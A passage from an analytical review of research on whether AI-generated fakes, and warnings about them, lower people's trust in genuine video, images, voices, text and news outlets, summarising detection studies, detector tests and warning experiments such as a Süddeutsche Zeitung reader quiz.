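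The argument about lost cues instead predicts a loss of discernment, so measuring discernment separately from general doubt can show which explanation is right. The alarm reply also assumes that warned people doubt without checking. If a warning led people to check where a video came from, their discernment should improve.

Simon and Altay describe research in which alarming coverage of misinformation, which mostly blamed social media, lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print. Warnings that single out a kind of source may therefore lead people to judge content by its source, which would fit the reply that trust depends on sources.

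### Doubt without a warning

Alarm does not easily explain doubt among people whom nobody has warned. Simon and Altay mention, as anecdotes, people growing suspicious of nature pictures and viral entertainment videos on social media. These people may have learned from their own mistakes. Anyone who has made a convincing clip for a dollar also knows what is possible without having read about it. If every "this is AI" comment under a video counted as a warning, almost no case of doubt could count against the theory that alarm causes doubt.

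Fakes and alarm about them also tend to appear together. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who had sold photographs of supposed ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. The newspaper may have spread doubt, but it was reacting to actual fakes. Separating the effect of the alarm from that of the fakes takes experiments that warn people without showing them a fake, such as those in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022).

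Even if warnings cause doubt, the doubt may be justified. A viewer who thinks that fakes accompany 1 per cent of false rumours when the true figure is 30 per cent needs a warning. Whether coverage is alarmist depends on how common fakes are, and a warning that was exaggerated in 2023 may be accurate now. Simon and Altay, who support the reply, expect the effect of alarming coverage to be small compared with that of whatever has been lowering trust in institutions for decades.

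### Judgements from 2023 that have aged

Habgood-Coote wrote that most deepfakes were "superbly janky". He cited a fake of the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky in which the head sat off-centre on a neck of a different colour, and inferred that convincing fakes were difficult to produce. That is no longer true. Hany Farid told WBUR (2025) that progress which used to take 12 to 24 months now takes 12 to 18 weeks. Habgood-Coote doesn't seem to have revised his judgement since May 2023, when he questioned the catastrophic predictions in the Marketplace interview *Should we worry about deepfakes and an “epistemic apocalypse”?* (2023). His confidence that little had changed depended on fakes being bad, though his account of why people can rely on recordings does not.

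Simon, Altay and Mercier's case relied less on generators being weak, because they already accepted in 2023 that people could find generated content indistinguishable from human work. They thought it unproven that AI could personalise messages effectively, and they knew of no argument that it would help misinformation far more than reliable news. In their 2025 update, Simon and Altay now assume that cheap, high-quality production will help misinformers more than reliable publishers. They also discuss at length the fear that people will doubt accurate information, which the 2023 paper mentioned only in passing. They still expect people to become choosier about sources rather than sceptical of everything.

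That update relies heavily on the elections of 2023 and 2024, and its evidence that fakes are rare is probably its most dated part. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, two months after the update appeared. By April 2026, The American Prospect had run the headline *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), the opposite of what Simon and Altay had found.

Harris's argument doesn't depend on fakes being of poor quality. In a 2024 paper, Harris accepts that deepfakes threaten knowledge and argues that automated detectors can't fully deal with the threat, which leaves trusted sources with more to do. Wihbey and Gregory responded differently to the release of Sora 2, though they could both be right. Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, took it as a reason to rely more on institutions, while Gregory,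 in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, warned that visual evidence itself was becoming unreliable.

### Where the three positions disagree

The argument about lost cues, the source reply and the alarm reply make different predictions about eight factual questions.

1. Can people tell generated content from genuine content? The argument about lost cues needs the answer to be no. The source reply can survive if the public can't, but not if newsrooms can't.
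2. What lowers belief in true content? It could be seeing fakes, in which case discernment should fall too, or it could be hearing about them, in which case only general scepticism should rise. According to the source reply, neither should matter much when a trusted source vouches for the content.
3. Where do doubtful people go? The source reply predicts that they turn to outlets they trust. Those who fear "reality apathy" expect them to give up on news.
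4. Does calling genuine evidence fake work better now that fakes are good? Simon, Altay and Mercier think that partisanship and existing trust in the accused matter more than the technology.
5. When polished writing became cheap, did employers and reviewers lose information, or did they fall back on references and reputations? The alarm reply has little to say about this.
6. Did earlier kinds of cheap fakes cause lasting doubt? Habgood-Coote says that new norms dealt with them, and Rini that people could always fall back on a better kind of recording.
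7. Can signatures, watermarks and labels replace the lost cues? If the source reply is right, a mark is worth only as much as whoever stands behind it. If the alarm reply is right, labels may make people doubt genuine content as well.
8. Is it better to train people to spot fakes or to make trustworthy sources easier to recognise? The alarm reply predicts that training will mostly make people more sceptical of everything, unless it teaches them something that distinguishes true items from false ones.

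## Can people still tell generated content from genuine content?

A fair test of whether people can tell generated content from genuine content has to measure both the share of fakes they catch and the share of genuine items they wrongly call fake. The difference between the two rates measures their skill, much as discernment measures how well people separate true items from false ones. A difference of zero means they have no skill.

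### Video

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 genuine five-second clips of people speaking in public and used seven recent generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. Most of the fakes were generated from a written description of the genuine clip, and the rest from its first frame. About 118 students, mostly at technical universities, watched a selection without sound. They identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and called 24.0 per cent of the genuine clips fake. In two other recent collections, whose fakes mostly alter or animate a face instead of generating the whole scene, they identified more of the fakes (74.5 per cent in Celeb-DF++ and 69.8 per cent in DeepSpeak v2) and called a similar share of the genuine clips fake.

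The students called fakes fake more than twice as often as they called genuine clips fake, which they couldn't have done by guessing. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", and its description of 52.6 per cent as barely above chance are therefore too gloomy. Only one generator, LTX 2.3, clearly fooled the students. When it worked from the first frame of a genuine clip, they identified 25.2 per cent of its fakes, almost exactly the rate at which they called genuine clips fake.

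The share of generated clips that students caught varied widely by generator, and higher-rated generators were not necessarily harder to detect. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but students caught 76.5 per cent of its clips. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and they caught only 42.7 per cent of the clips it made from text. Each figure rests on roughly 100 answers, so the exact order of the generators by detection rate is uncertain.

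People do no better with everyday scenes. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They identified 61.5 per cent of the generated clips and called about 37 per cent of the genuine ones generated. In a smaller study, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers judged 36 clips. They identified 43 per cent of the clips generated from text, and called 36 per cent of all genuine clips and about half of the genuine nature clips AI-generated. They identified 79 per cent of the clips made by animating a still picture, the technique that fooled the *DF26* students most often. *Synthetic Realities* and *DF26* used different versions of the LTX generator, which may explain the difference.

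Viewers in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 57 per cent of the generated clips and 36 per cent of the genuine ones AI, so they gave that answer slightly less than half the time. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that viewers lean towards assuming a clip is synthetic. Only with nature footage were viewers about as likely to call a genuine clip AI as to call it genuine.

Barari, Lucas and Munger found that an older generation of deepfake videos was no more credible than fake text. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, since the students in *DF26* had far more trouble with fully generated scenes than with the older kind of altered face.

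### Images and voices

How well people recognise generated images depends heavily on how researchers choose the images. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) generated portraits with Midjourney, kept the most realistic ones and mixed them with genuine photographs. His 165 users caught 51.8 per cent of the fakes and called 44.2 per cent of the genuine photographs fake, which is close to guessing. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study of 50,444 people who did much better, recognising 76 per cent of synthetic photographs and mistaking 26 per cent of authentic ones for synthetic. Pavão defends his selection by arguing that people who post generated pictures also choose the best ones. This is reasonable for deliberate deception, but the selection makes his figures a poor estimate of how well people recognise the average generated picture.

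People can even do worse than chance at telling generated images from genuine ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants identified about 20 per cent of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic, but they also called about 38 per cent of the genuine photographs synthetic. They had evidently noticed some difference between the two sets but misinterpreted it.

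How well people detect an AI voice depends on whether it is generic or a clone of a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people took a clone for the person it imitated about 80 per cent of the time and recognised it as AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time. They also mistook about a third of the human voices for AI. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners single sentences. Listeners identified 59 per cent of the generic voices as AI and mistook 19 per cent of the human voices for AI. With clones, those figures were 42 and 38 per cent, so listeners could barely tell clones from human voices.

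*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human voices from AI voices in the opening seconds of scam calls. They were right 37.5 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this as worse than random guessing, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so a person guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. Listeners took pauses and "um" as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. Listeners also distrusted voices that sounded too smooth or too clear.

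### Text: who wrote it, and whether it is true

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that readers couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, even when the machine text came from small models. The 1,054 participants rated each text separately on whether a human or a machine wrote it and on whether it was legitimate or fake. The study separated these questions because a machine can write a true article and a person can write a false one. For a video of an event, the two questions are almost the same.

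Other studies also show that most people are poor at this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that people judging personal profiles and similar self-descriptions in six experiments were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and that training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent in another study. Such errors also affect genuine writers. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged 30 texts written entirely by people. They called 13 AI-written and 12 a mixture, and recognised only 5 as human work.

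People who use chatbots a lot may be an exception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine paid freelancers tried to tell articles from American newspapers and magazines apart from AI articles with the same headlines. The five who often used chatbots for writing identified 92.7 per cent of the AI articles and mistook about 4 per cent of the human ones for AI. The other four, who rarely or never used chatbots for writing, identified 56.7 per cent of the AI articles and mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI.

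The participants who frequently used language models knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and took correct grammar as a sign of human writing, though the human articles contained more mistakes. The majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection.

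Nine people are too few to show how common such skill is, and the skill can fail suddenly. One of the five caught at least 87 per cent of the articles from two earlier models but only 17 per cent of those from the newer o1-pro, because this reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author. The models date from 2024, and those of late 2026 may leave fewer traces. Practice without exposure to chatbots seems to help little, since *TURING* (2026) found that people improved by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent as they judged more texts.

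Knowing that a machine wrote a text doesn't show whether the text is accurate. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three members of their own team assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The questions in the last round were about things that didn't exist. One chatbot described a UNESCO charter on AI education that nobody had adopted. Another correctly said the charter didn't exist but then listed changes it had supposedly made, and none of the three assessors objected. They tended to give higher scores to long answers that cited many sources, even if the sources were irrelevant.

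Oliveira and colleagues conclude that errors become harder to spot as answers become more fluent. This is plausible and fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that readers rated polished fabrications about as highly as accurate summaries. The study can't establish it, though, because it didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same error. If Oliveira and colleagues are right, better writing leads readers to believe too much rather than too little.

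### Automated detectors

Software could make up for what people miss, but it currently does so only for some kinds of content. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. They measured how often each one rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on Celeb-DF++, but between 44 and 70 per cent on *DF26*.

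Much of the failure came from old training data. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from the generator HunyuanVideo, it scored 93 per cent or more on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data, but 70 per cent on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 barely changed the detector's average score, and retraining on LTX clips lowered it. A detector's maker can't know in advance how well retraining will work on the next generator.

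People and software also make different mistakes. Three of the nine detectors scored about 80 per cent or more on the LTX clips that students couldn't distinguish from genuine footage. Eight of the nine did worse than guessing on the Grok clips, which students mostly caught. A newsroom that used both people and software would therefore catch more generated clips than one that used either alone, though it would still need to check where the footage came from.

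Text detectors do much better on ordinary AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and a set of AI texts, and both classified every text correctly. *TURING* found 88 per cent accuracy for the two detectors it tested, well above that of its human readers.

Detectors are less reliable when people edit with AI or try to hide that they have used it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of research papers. At the chosen threshold, neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a chatbot had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. When an AI wrote the abstract and a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, reworked it, the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent. Russell and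 colleagues had found that Pangram still caught 90 per cent of disguised articles, so the result depends on the disguise and perhaps on the kind of text. If the newer figures are typical, a detector is more likely to flag an honest writer who used AI to tidy up a draft than a cheat who disguised AI-written text.

### Do people know how well they do?

People who can't tell fakes from genuine items become doubtful only if they realise they can't. Xue and colleagues looked for three kinds of overconfidence: expecting a higher score than one gets, thinking oneself better at the task than other people, and being too sure of a particular judgement.

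On average, participants expected to get 61.9 per cent of the clips right and got 62.5 per cent. Their confidence in each answer also roughly matched their accuracy. But they overrated themselves relative to others, placing themselves on average at the 63rd percentile, when the true average is by definition the 50th.

The averages hide large errors, in both directions, in participants' predictions of their own scores. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64 and got 82. Some of this is luck. With 18 clips each, scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points even if everyone were equally skilled, and the actual figure was 14. Many people in the lowest quarter were probably unlucky rather than unaware of their own limits.

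Participants who were too sure of their individual judgements were also more willing to share clips with friends or family, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of excess certainty. This was true of clips they took to be genuine, but when they thought a clip was AI-generated, greater certainty went with less willingness to share it. They were also more inclined to call clips genuine. The data are correlational, but they suggest that overconfident people are more likely to spread fakes than to doubt genuine footage.

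### Genuine items that people call fake

Someone who mistakes fakes for genuine content believes too much. The claim that people will come to doubt true content concerns the opposite error, rejecting genuine items, which most of these papers treat as secondary.

| Who judged what | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, clips of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 24% | 29 |
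| American adults, everyday clips (Xue and colleagues) | 62% | 37% | 25 |
| Viewers, clips made from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| Web users, hand-picked portraits (Pavão) | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| Listeners, generic AI voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| Listeners, voice clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Readers who rarely or never use chatbots (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 5 |
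| Readers who often use chatbots to write (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 89 |

Except for the frequent chatbot users, people in these tests rejected between a fifth and a half of the genuine items as AI-generated. Listeners said they suspected clear voices, and readers said they suspected unusual words, so careful speakers and writers are likely to attract more suspicion than careless ones.

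The two rows for Lavan and colleagues are the best evidence here that better fakes cast doubt on genuine recordings. Two groups of 50 listeners heard the same 40 human voices. The group that heard them alongside generic AI voices called 81 per cent of them human, compared with 62 per cent for the group that heard them alongside clones. A third group heard all three kinds together and called 72 per cent of the human voices human.

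Better fakes reduced listeners' discernment but didn't make them more sceptical overall, as in the bribery example. All three groups called about 60 per cent of the voices they heard human. Most of their "AI" verdicts fell on fakes when the fakes were easy to recognise, but more fell on genuine voices when the fakes were good. Having to choose between two answers may have produced part of this pattern, because people who expect a certain share of fakes will keep looking until they find that many.

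### Tests and ordinary viewing

Nearly all these tests use equal numbers of genuine and fake items, unlike ordinary feeds. Suppose 5 clips in every 100 are fake and people judge them as the students in *DF26* did. They would catch 2 or 3 of the 5 fakes but also call about 23 of the 95 genuine clips fake, so about nine out of ten of the clips they called fake would be genuine. People would probably call fewer clips fake if they knew fakes were rare. The students weren't told how many fakes to expect, yet most called about half of the clips fake.

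Tests also remove information that people could use to judge content by its source. Shykula and colleagues discarded every clip with visible text, including logos and captions, so that detectors couldn't use the text as a shortcut. This makes sense for testing detectors, but it also kept viewers from seeing which broadcaster had shown a clip. The results therefore show how well people judge content alone, not how well they judge it when they also know who supplied it.

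The video studies above also used silent clips, except for *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), whose clips show public figures speaking aloud. Shykula et al. and Xue et al. name the lack of sound as a limitation. Sound could expose fakes when the lips don't match the speech, or it could make them more convincing. Tavus's avatar fooled many people in video calls that had both sound and conversation, so neither is a reliable safeguard against fakes.

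People taking detection tests are looking for fakes. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary viewing by showing each person a single educational video and asking only afterwards whether it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the unaltered version, 10 to 14 per cent said yes, far fewer than in the tests with many clips, and around 40 per cent didn't know. These experiments date from 2023, before most people had seen a convincing generated video, so suspicion may be higher now.

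Uncertainty about alteration didn't stop people from believing the video. In two of the three experiments, people who saw the unaltered version rated its credibility at about 6.2 out of 7, even though more than half of them suspected alteration or weren't sure. But people who thought the video was altered found it less credible, whether or not they were right.

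## Do fakes and warnings about fakes lower belief in true content?

People might suspect a genuine item is fake because they have seen fakes or because they have heard about them. Researchers have mostly tested these causes separately, and so far warnings have had the clearest harmful effect on belief in genuine items.

### What seeing a fake does

Vaccari and Chadwick ran the first experiment on how political deepfakes affect viewers before convincing deepfakes were easy to make. In a newspaper article, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, they wrote that the experiment pointed to a spiral from uncertainty to distrust to cynicism. The headline went further than the evidence, since they had measured trust only in news on social media. Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, objected that the newspaper had changed the headline without asking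 and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

The experiment used a BuzzFeed video in which a deepfake of Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, then a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. Each of 2,005 British adults saw a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that ended with it, or the whole video. They were then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". About 16 per cent said yes, and this figure hardly varied between versions. The share who answered "I don't know" varied more, at 35.1 per cent for the short clip, 36.9 per cent for the longer clip and 27.5 per cent for the whole video.

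People who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for their earlier trust. The two clips raised the share of uncertain people by 0.085, so they lowered trust through uncertainty by only about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175). They had no detectable effect on trust by any other route. Every group in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment saw a deepfake, so the result could equally mean that an honest explanation raises trust a little. Participants didn't judge any genuine items, so the experiment can't show whether discernment changed.

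A fake can't make people doubtful if nobody notices it. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise and asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. When all five clips were genuine, 34.1 per cent said yes, compared with 32.9 per cent when one was a deepfake, so including the fake did not make people more suspicious.

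Seeing the same fake again can even make people believe it more, as research on fluency would predict. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports this effect in several countries, and finds it was stronger among participants who got their news mainly from social media.

People seem to lose trust in media only once they learn that they have been deceived. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) gave 951 Germans either a genuine news item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They measured how credible people found audio-visual media before and after telling the deceived participants that their item was fake. Credibility fell after the reveal in all three formats. It did not fall among people who had received a genuine item, so answering the same questions twice can't explain the drop. However,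 even people who had received only genuine media became less confident in their ability to tell real from fake.

People who have just been fooled may be right to trust recordings a little less. Whether this does harm depends on how they judge the next true item and the next false one. *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect* (Choi, 2026) reports a two-wave experiment in which participants saw fake celebrity news on social media, as text or as video. Those who found it hard to judge became less confident that they could tell truth from falsehood. They then found a later, unrelated story less credible and were less inclined to engage with it. The doubt carried over only when both stories were text or both were video, which suggests that people had come to distrust a medium rather than news in general.

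But the later stories in Choi's experiment were fake too, so people were right to disbelieve them. Without true stories for comparison, the experiment can't show whether people had become more discerning or only more sceptical.

Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured belief in genuine news in an online experiment. People normally found news from reliable sources more credible, and so shared it more. A plausible deepfake on the same platform weakened that advantage, especially if the platform had labelled it as a deepfake. This counts against the reply that trust depends on sources, which predicts that people should still believe a true story from a trusted source when there are fakes around it. The result also looks more like a loss of discernment than a rise in general scepticism, because people relied less on the source's reliability even though it was still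 a useful guide.

There is little other evidence. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, and narrowed 2,004 papers to 22. Eight of these found an effect on beliefs, but only two of the eight concerned beliefs about authentic information. One was Vaccari and Chadwick's. In the other, by Ahmed, Wang and Bee, people rated a news article as real or fake, some then watched a deepfake, and everyone rated the article again. Seeing a deepfake of a public figure changed how people perceived real information about that figure.

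Only six of the 22 studies compared deepfakes with the same falsehood in another form, such as text. In the rest, any effect may have come from the falsehood itself rather than the deepfake format. Ching and colleagues conclude that speculation about deepfakes has far outpaced research on their harms. Their list leaves out some relevant experiments, including Weikmann's, but adding them would not change much.

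### What a warning does

Ternovski and colleagues ran two experiments on Americans in 2020. In the first, with 1,396 participants, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not identify the clip as a deepfake.

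Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake (d = 0.3) and by 0.73 points for the genuine recording (d = 0.5). The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002, in which Mitt Romney promises to protect a woman's right to choose. Among 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican, the warning raised the average rating by 0.26 points (d = 0.2).

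| Clip | Warning | Said it wasn't a deepfake | Neither | Said it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine Romney clip | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine Romney clip | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The warning added 11 percentage points to the share of people who called the deepfake a deepfake and 10 points to the share who called the genuine Romney clip one. Those changes nearly cancel out when fake and genuine clips are equally common. But if 5 of every 100 clips were fake, warned viewers would reject about 10 more genuine clips and catch about 0.5 more fakes, which means they would reject roughly 18 genuine clips for each extra fake they caught.

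The warning also lowered, by 14 percentage points, the share of people who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion. This is the paper's most worrying result because it concerns a fact about Romney rather than an opinion about a video. However, the clip was twenty years old and surprising, and people may give up a surprising fact more easily than a familiar one.

These experiments show that warnings raise general scepticism, which fits the argument that alarm causes the doubt. That argument also predicts that warnings leave discernment unchanged, but the experiments are weak evidence for this because participants had almost no discernment to lose. The deepfake put the actor's own face over the actor's own performance, and even people who saw no warning couldn't tell it from the real recording.

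Tulin and colleagues had the same difficulty with news headlines. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a similar video in which the same tools make a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes. The third group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four of them genuine and four false and generated by AI, and said whether each event had ever occurred.

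People who had watched the Putin video called more of the news false than people who had watched nothing (odds ratio 1.16). That is about the difference between calling 50 items in 100 false and calling 54. The effect was much the same for genuine and false items. The potato video had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but the two videos' effects did not differ detectably. It is therefore unclear whether the talk of disinformation caused the effect or whether demonstrating what the tools can do was enough.

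Discernment was close to zero in both groups, with a d′ of 0.12 for people who watched no video and 0.14 for those who watched the Putin video. The task was hard because the researchers had used a pre-test to avoid items that nearly everyone judged alike. On the scale used earlier, where a higher c means more scepticism, c was 0.07 without a video and 0.22 after the Putin video, but the difference in c between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

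The two tests disagree because the odds ratio comes from a model that treats about 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight of them. This makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The comparison of c counts each person once, so it is more reliable. The effect is believable mainly because it is in the same direction as Ternovski's.

A later experiment, the second of three in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), did not find that a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to call a genuine recording a deepfake. Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Some saw the genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another actor's face. Those who read the warning first were, if anything, less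 likely to call the genuine recording a deepfake (d = −0.38, 95 per cent interval −0.82 to 0.07). The interval excludes even the smaller of the two effects that Ternovski and colleagues found with genuine clips.

Yet the same warning made people rely less on the recording. On a scale from −3 to +3, their belief that the official was guilty fell from 2.18 to 1.49 (d = 0.60). People seem to be able to discount a video without deciding that it is fake, so researchers who ask only "is this a deepfake?" may miss some of the doubt.

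Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings, but their own figures are more favorable to warnings. Among people who saw the genuine recording, 35 of 39 judged the official guilty based on the video without a warning, and 32 of 39 did so with one. For the face-swapped version, 32 of 37 did so without a warning and 25 of 40 with one. The warning seems to have reduced reliance on the fake more than on the genuine recording, which would be a gain in discernment. With groups this small, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with larger groups.

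A more specific warning doesn't clearly help people tell fake videos from genuine ones. Lewis and colleagues told a separate group that at least one of the five Tom Cruise clips was a deepfake and asked which. Only 21.6 per cent chose the deepfake alone, and picking one clip at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. Nearly half chose more than one clip, so they wrongly picked at least one that was genuine. The researchers suspect that the warning raised scepticism about all the videos. But they did not ask the same question of people who hadn't read the warning, and the wording "at least one" gave participants a reason to pick several.

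Warnings about generated text have had the opposite effect to the one Clark and Lewandowsky saw with video. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports experiments in which a warning beforehand lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did little to reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. A survey question about trust in a kind of content is therefore a poor guide to how people treat a particular item.

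Warnings can also lower trust in news outlets, as they did among Dobber's Dutch participants. Trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations among the German newspaper's readers after Campante and colleagues drew their attention to how hard AI images are to spot.

### One sitting and one warning

None of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed included a longer-term follow-up, and researchers questioned people straight after they had seen the deepfake. Ternovski's two experiments and the Canadian one also each took place within a single survey. Levine's claim that suspicion wears off and people return to believing is therefore almost untested for synthetic media, as is Hameleers's fear that suspicion becomes permanent.

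The limited follow-up evidence concerns opinions of politicians rather than trust in video. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries in which deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politicians shown, an effect that had mostly faded by the end of the week. Trust in video may recover faster or slower than that. Ching and colleagues raise another possibility, known as the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget their reason for discounting it. A warned viewer might then come to believe the fake instead of remaining doubtful.

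The warnings in these experiments were also more forceful than most that people encounter. Ternovski and colleagues placed theirs directly above the clip, so a person who read "WARNING" would naturally suspect that it was about that video. A news report about deepfakes is not about a particular clip that someone sees days later. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this gap in time, and also that people usually learn about deepfakes from news outlets, whose reputation affects how people receive the information.

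In another way, the experiments may understate the effect, because they test what one more warning does to people who have already heard many. Lewis and colleagues found that about 36 per cent of their British participants knew of deepfakes before taking part, and that share must be far higher now. If most of the doubt comes from the first few warnings, an experiment in 2026 could find almost no effect even though earlier warnings had made the public much more sceptical.

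Even the Canadians who had watched no video leaned slightly towards calling news false. Tulin and colleagues suspect that repeated warnings are the reason, though being asked to judge news may be enough to cause this. Once everyone has been warned, researchers can't test the explanation by comparing warned and unwarned people. They would need surveys that ask similar people to judge the same genuine items year after year.

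There is even less evidence from outside experiments. Ching and colleagues cite a study, by their co-author Twomey and others, of tweets about the war in Ukraine. It found that the most common misinformation involving deepfakes was the claim that genuine footage was a deepfake. Such tweets show that some people publicly call genuine footage fake, but not how many readers believe the claim or whether the people posting it do.

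## Do doubtful people turn to trusted outlets or away from news?

Lower trust on a questionnaire doesn't show what people do next. They might rely more on outlets they already know, as the source reply predicts, or give up on news, as those who fear "reality apathy" expect. The most direct evidence comes from a German newspaper that made some of its readers doubt what they saw and then tracked whether they came back.

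### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

*Süddeutsche Zeitung* is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, Campante and colleagues, one of whom works for the paper, offered its readers a short quiz. Subscribers got it by email, and 1 per cent of visitors to the website saw it in a pop-up window. In total, 17,199 people took part.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures, each with one genuine picture and one AI-generated one. They had to say whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither came from AI. They were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and more than a third got all three pairs wrong. The other half saw only genuine pictures and had to say which countries they showed, which they got right 88 per cent of the time.

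Most people who took the AI quiz noticed that they were struggling. They rated its difficulty at 4.7 out of 6, compared with 1.5 for the other quiz. Their worry about realistic disinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, from an average of about 5.5 to 5.7. It had little room to rise because the scale ends at 6. They also came to trust every outlet and platform in the survey less, including the newspaper itself.

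| Outlet or platform | Trust without the AI quiz (out of 3) | Fall after the AI quiz, in points | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Average of all six | 1.38 | 0.037 | 0.09 |

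The team's 2025 working paper put the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, and its July 2026 slides put it at 0.05. Both figures fit the table, because 0.05 describes a typical single outlet and 0.1 matches the average of all six. Average trust varies less from person to person than trust in a single outlet, because someone who distrusts *Bild* may trust ARD. A similar fall in points is therefore a larger fraction of the average's standard deviation.

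The fall is small on either measure. The drop in trust in the newspaper was equivalent to about one reader in 50 lowering their answer by one step.

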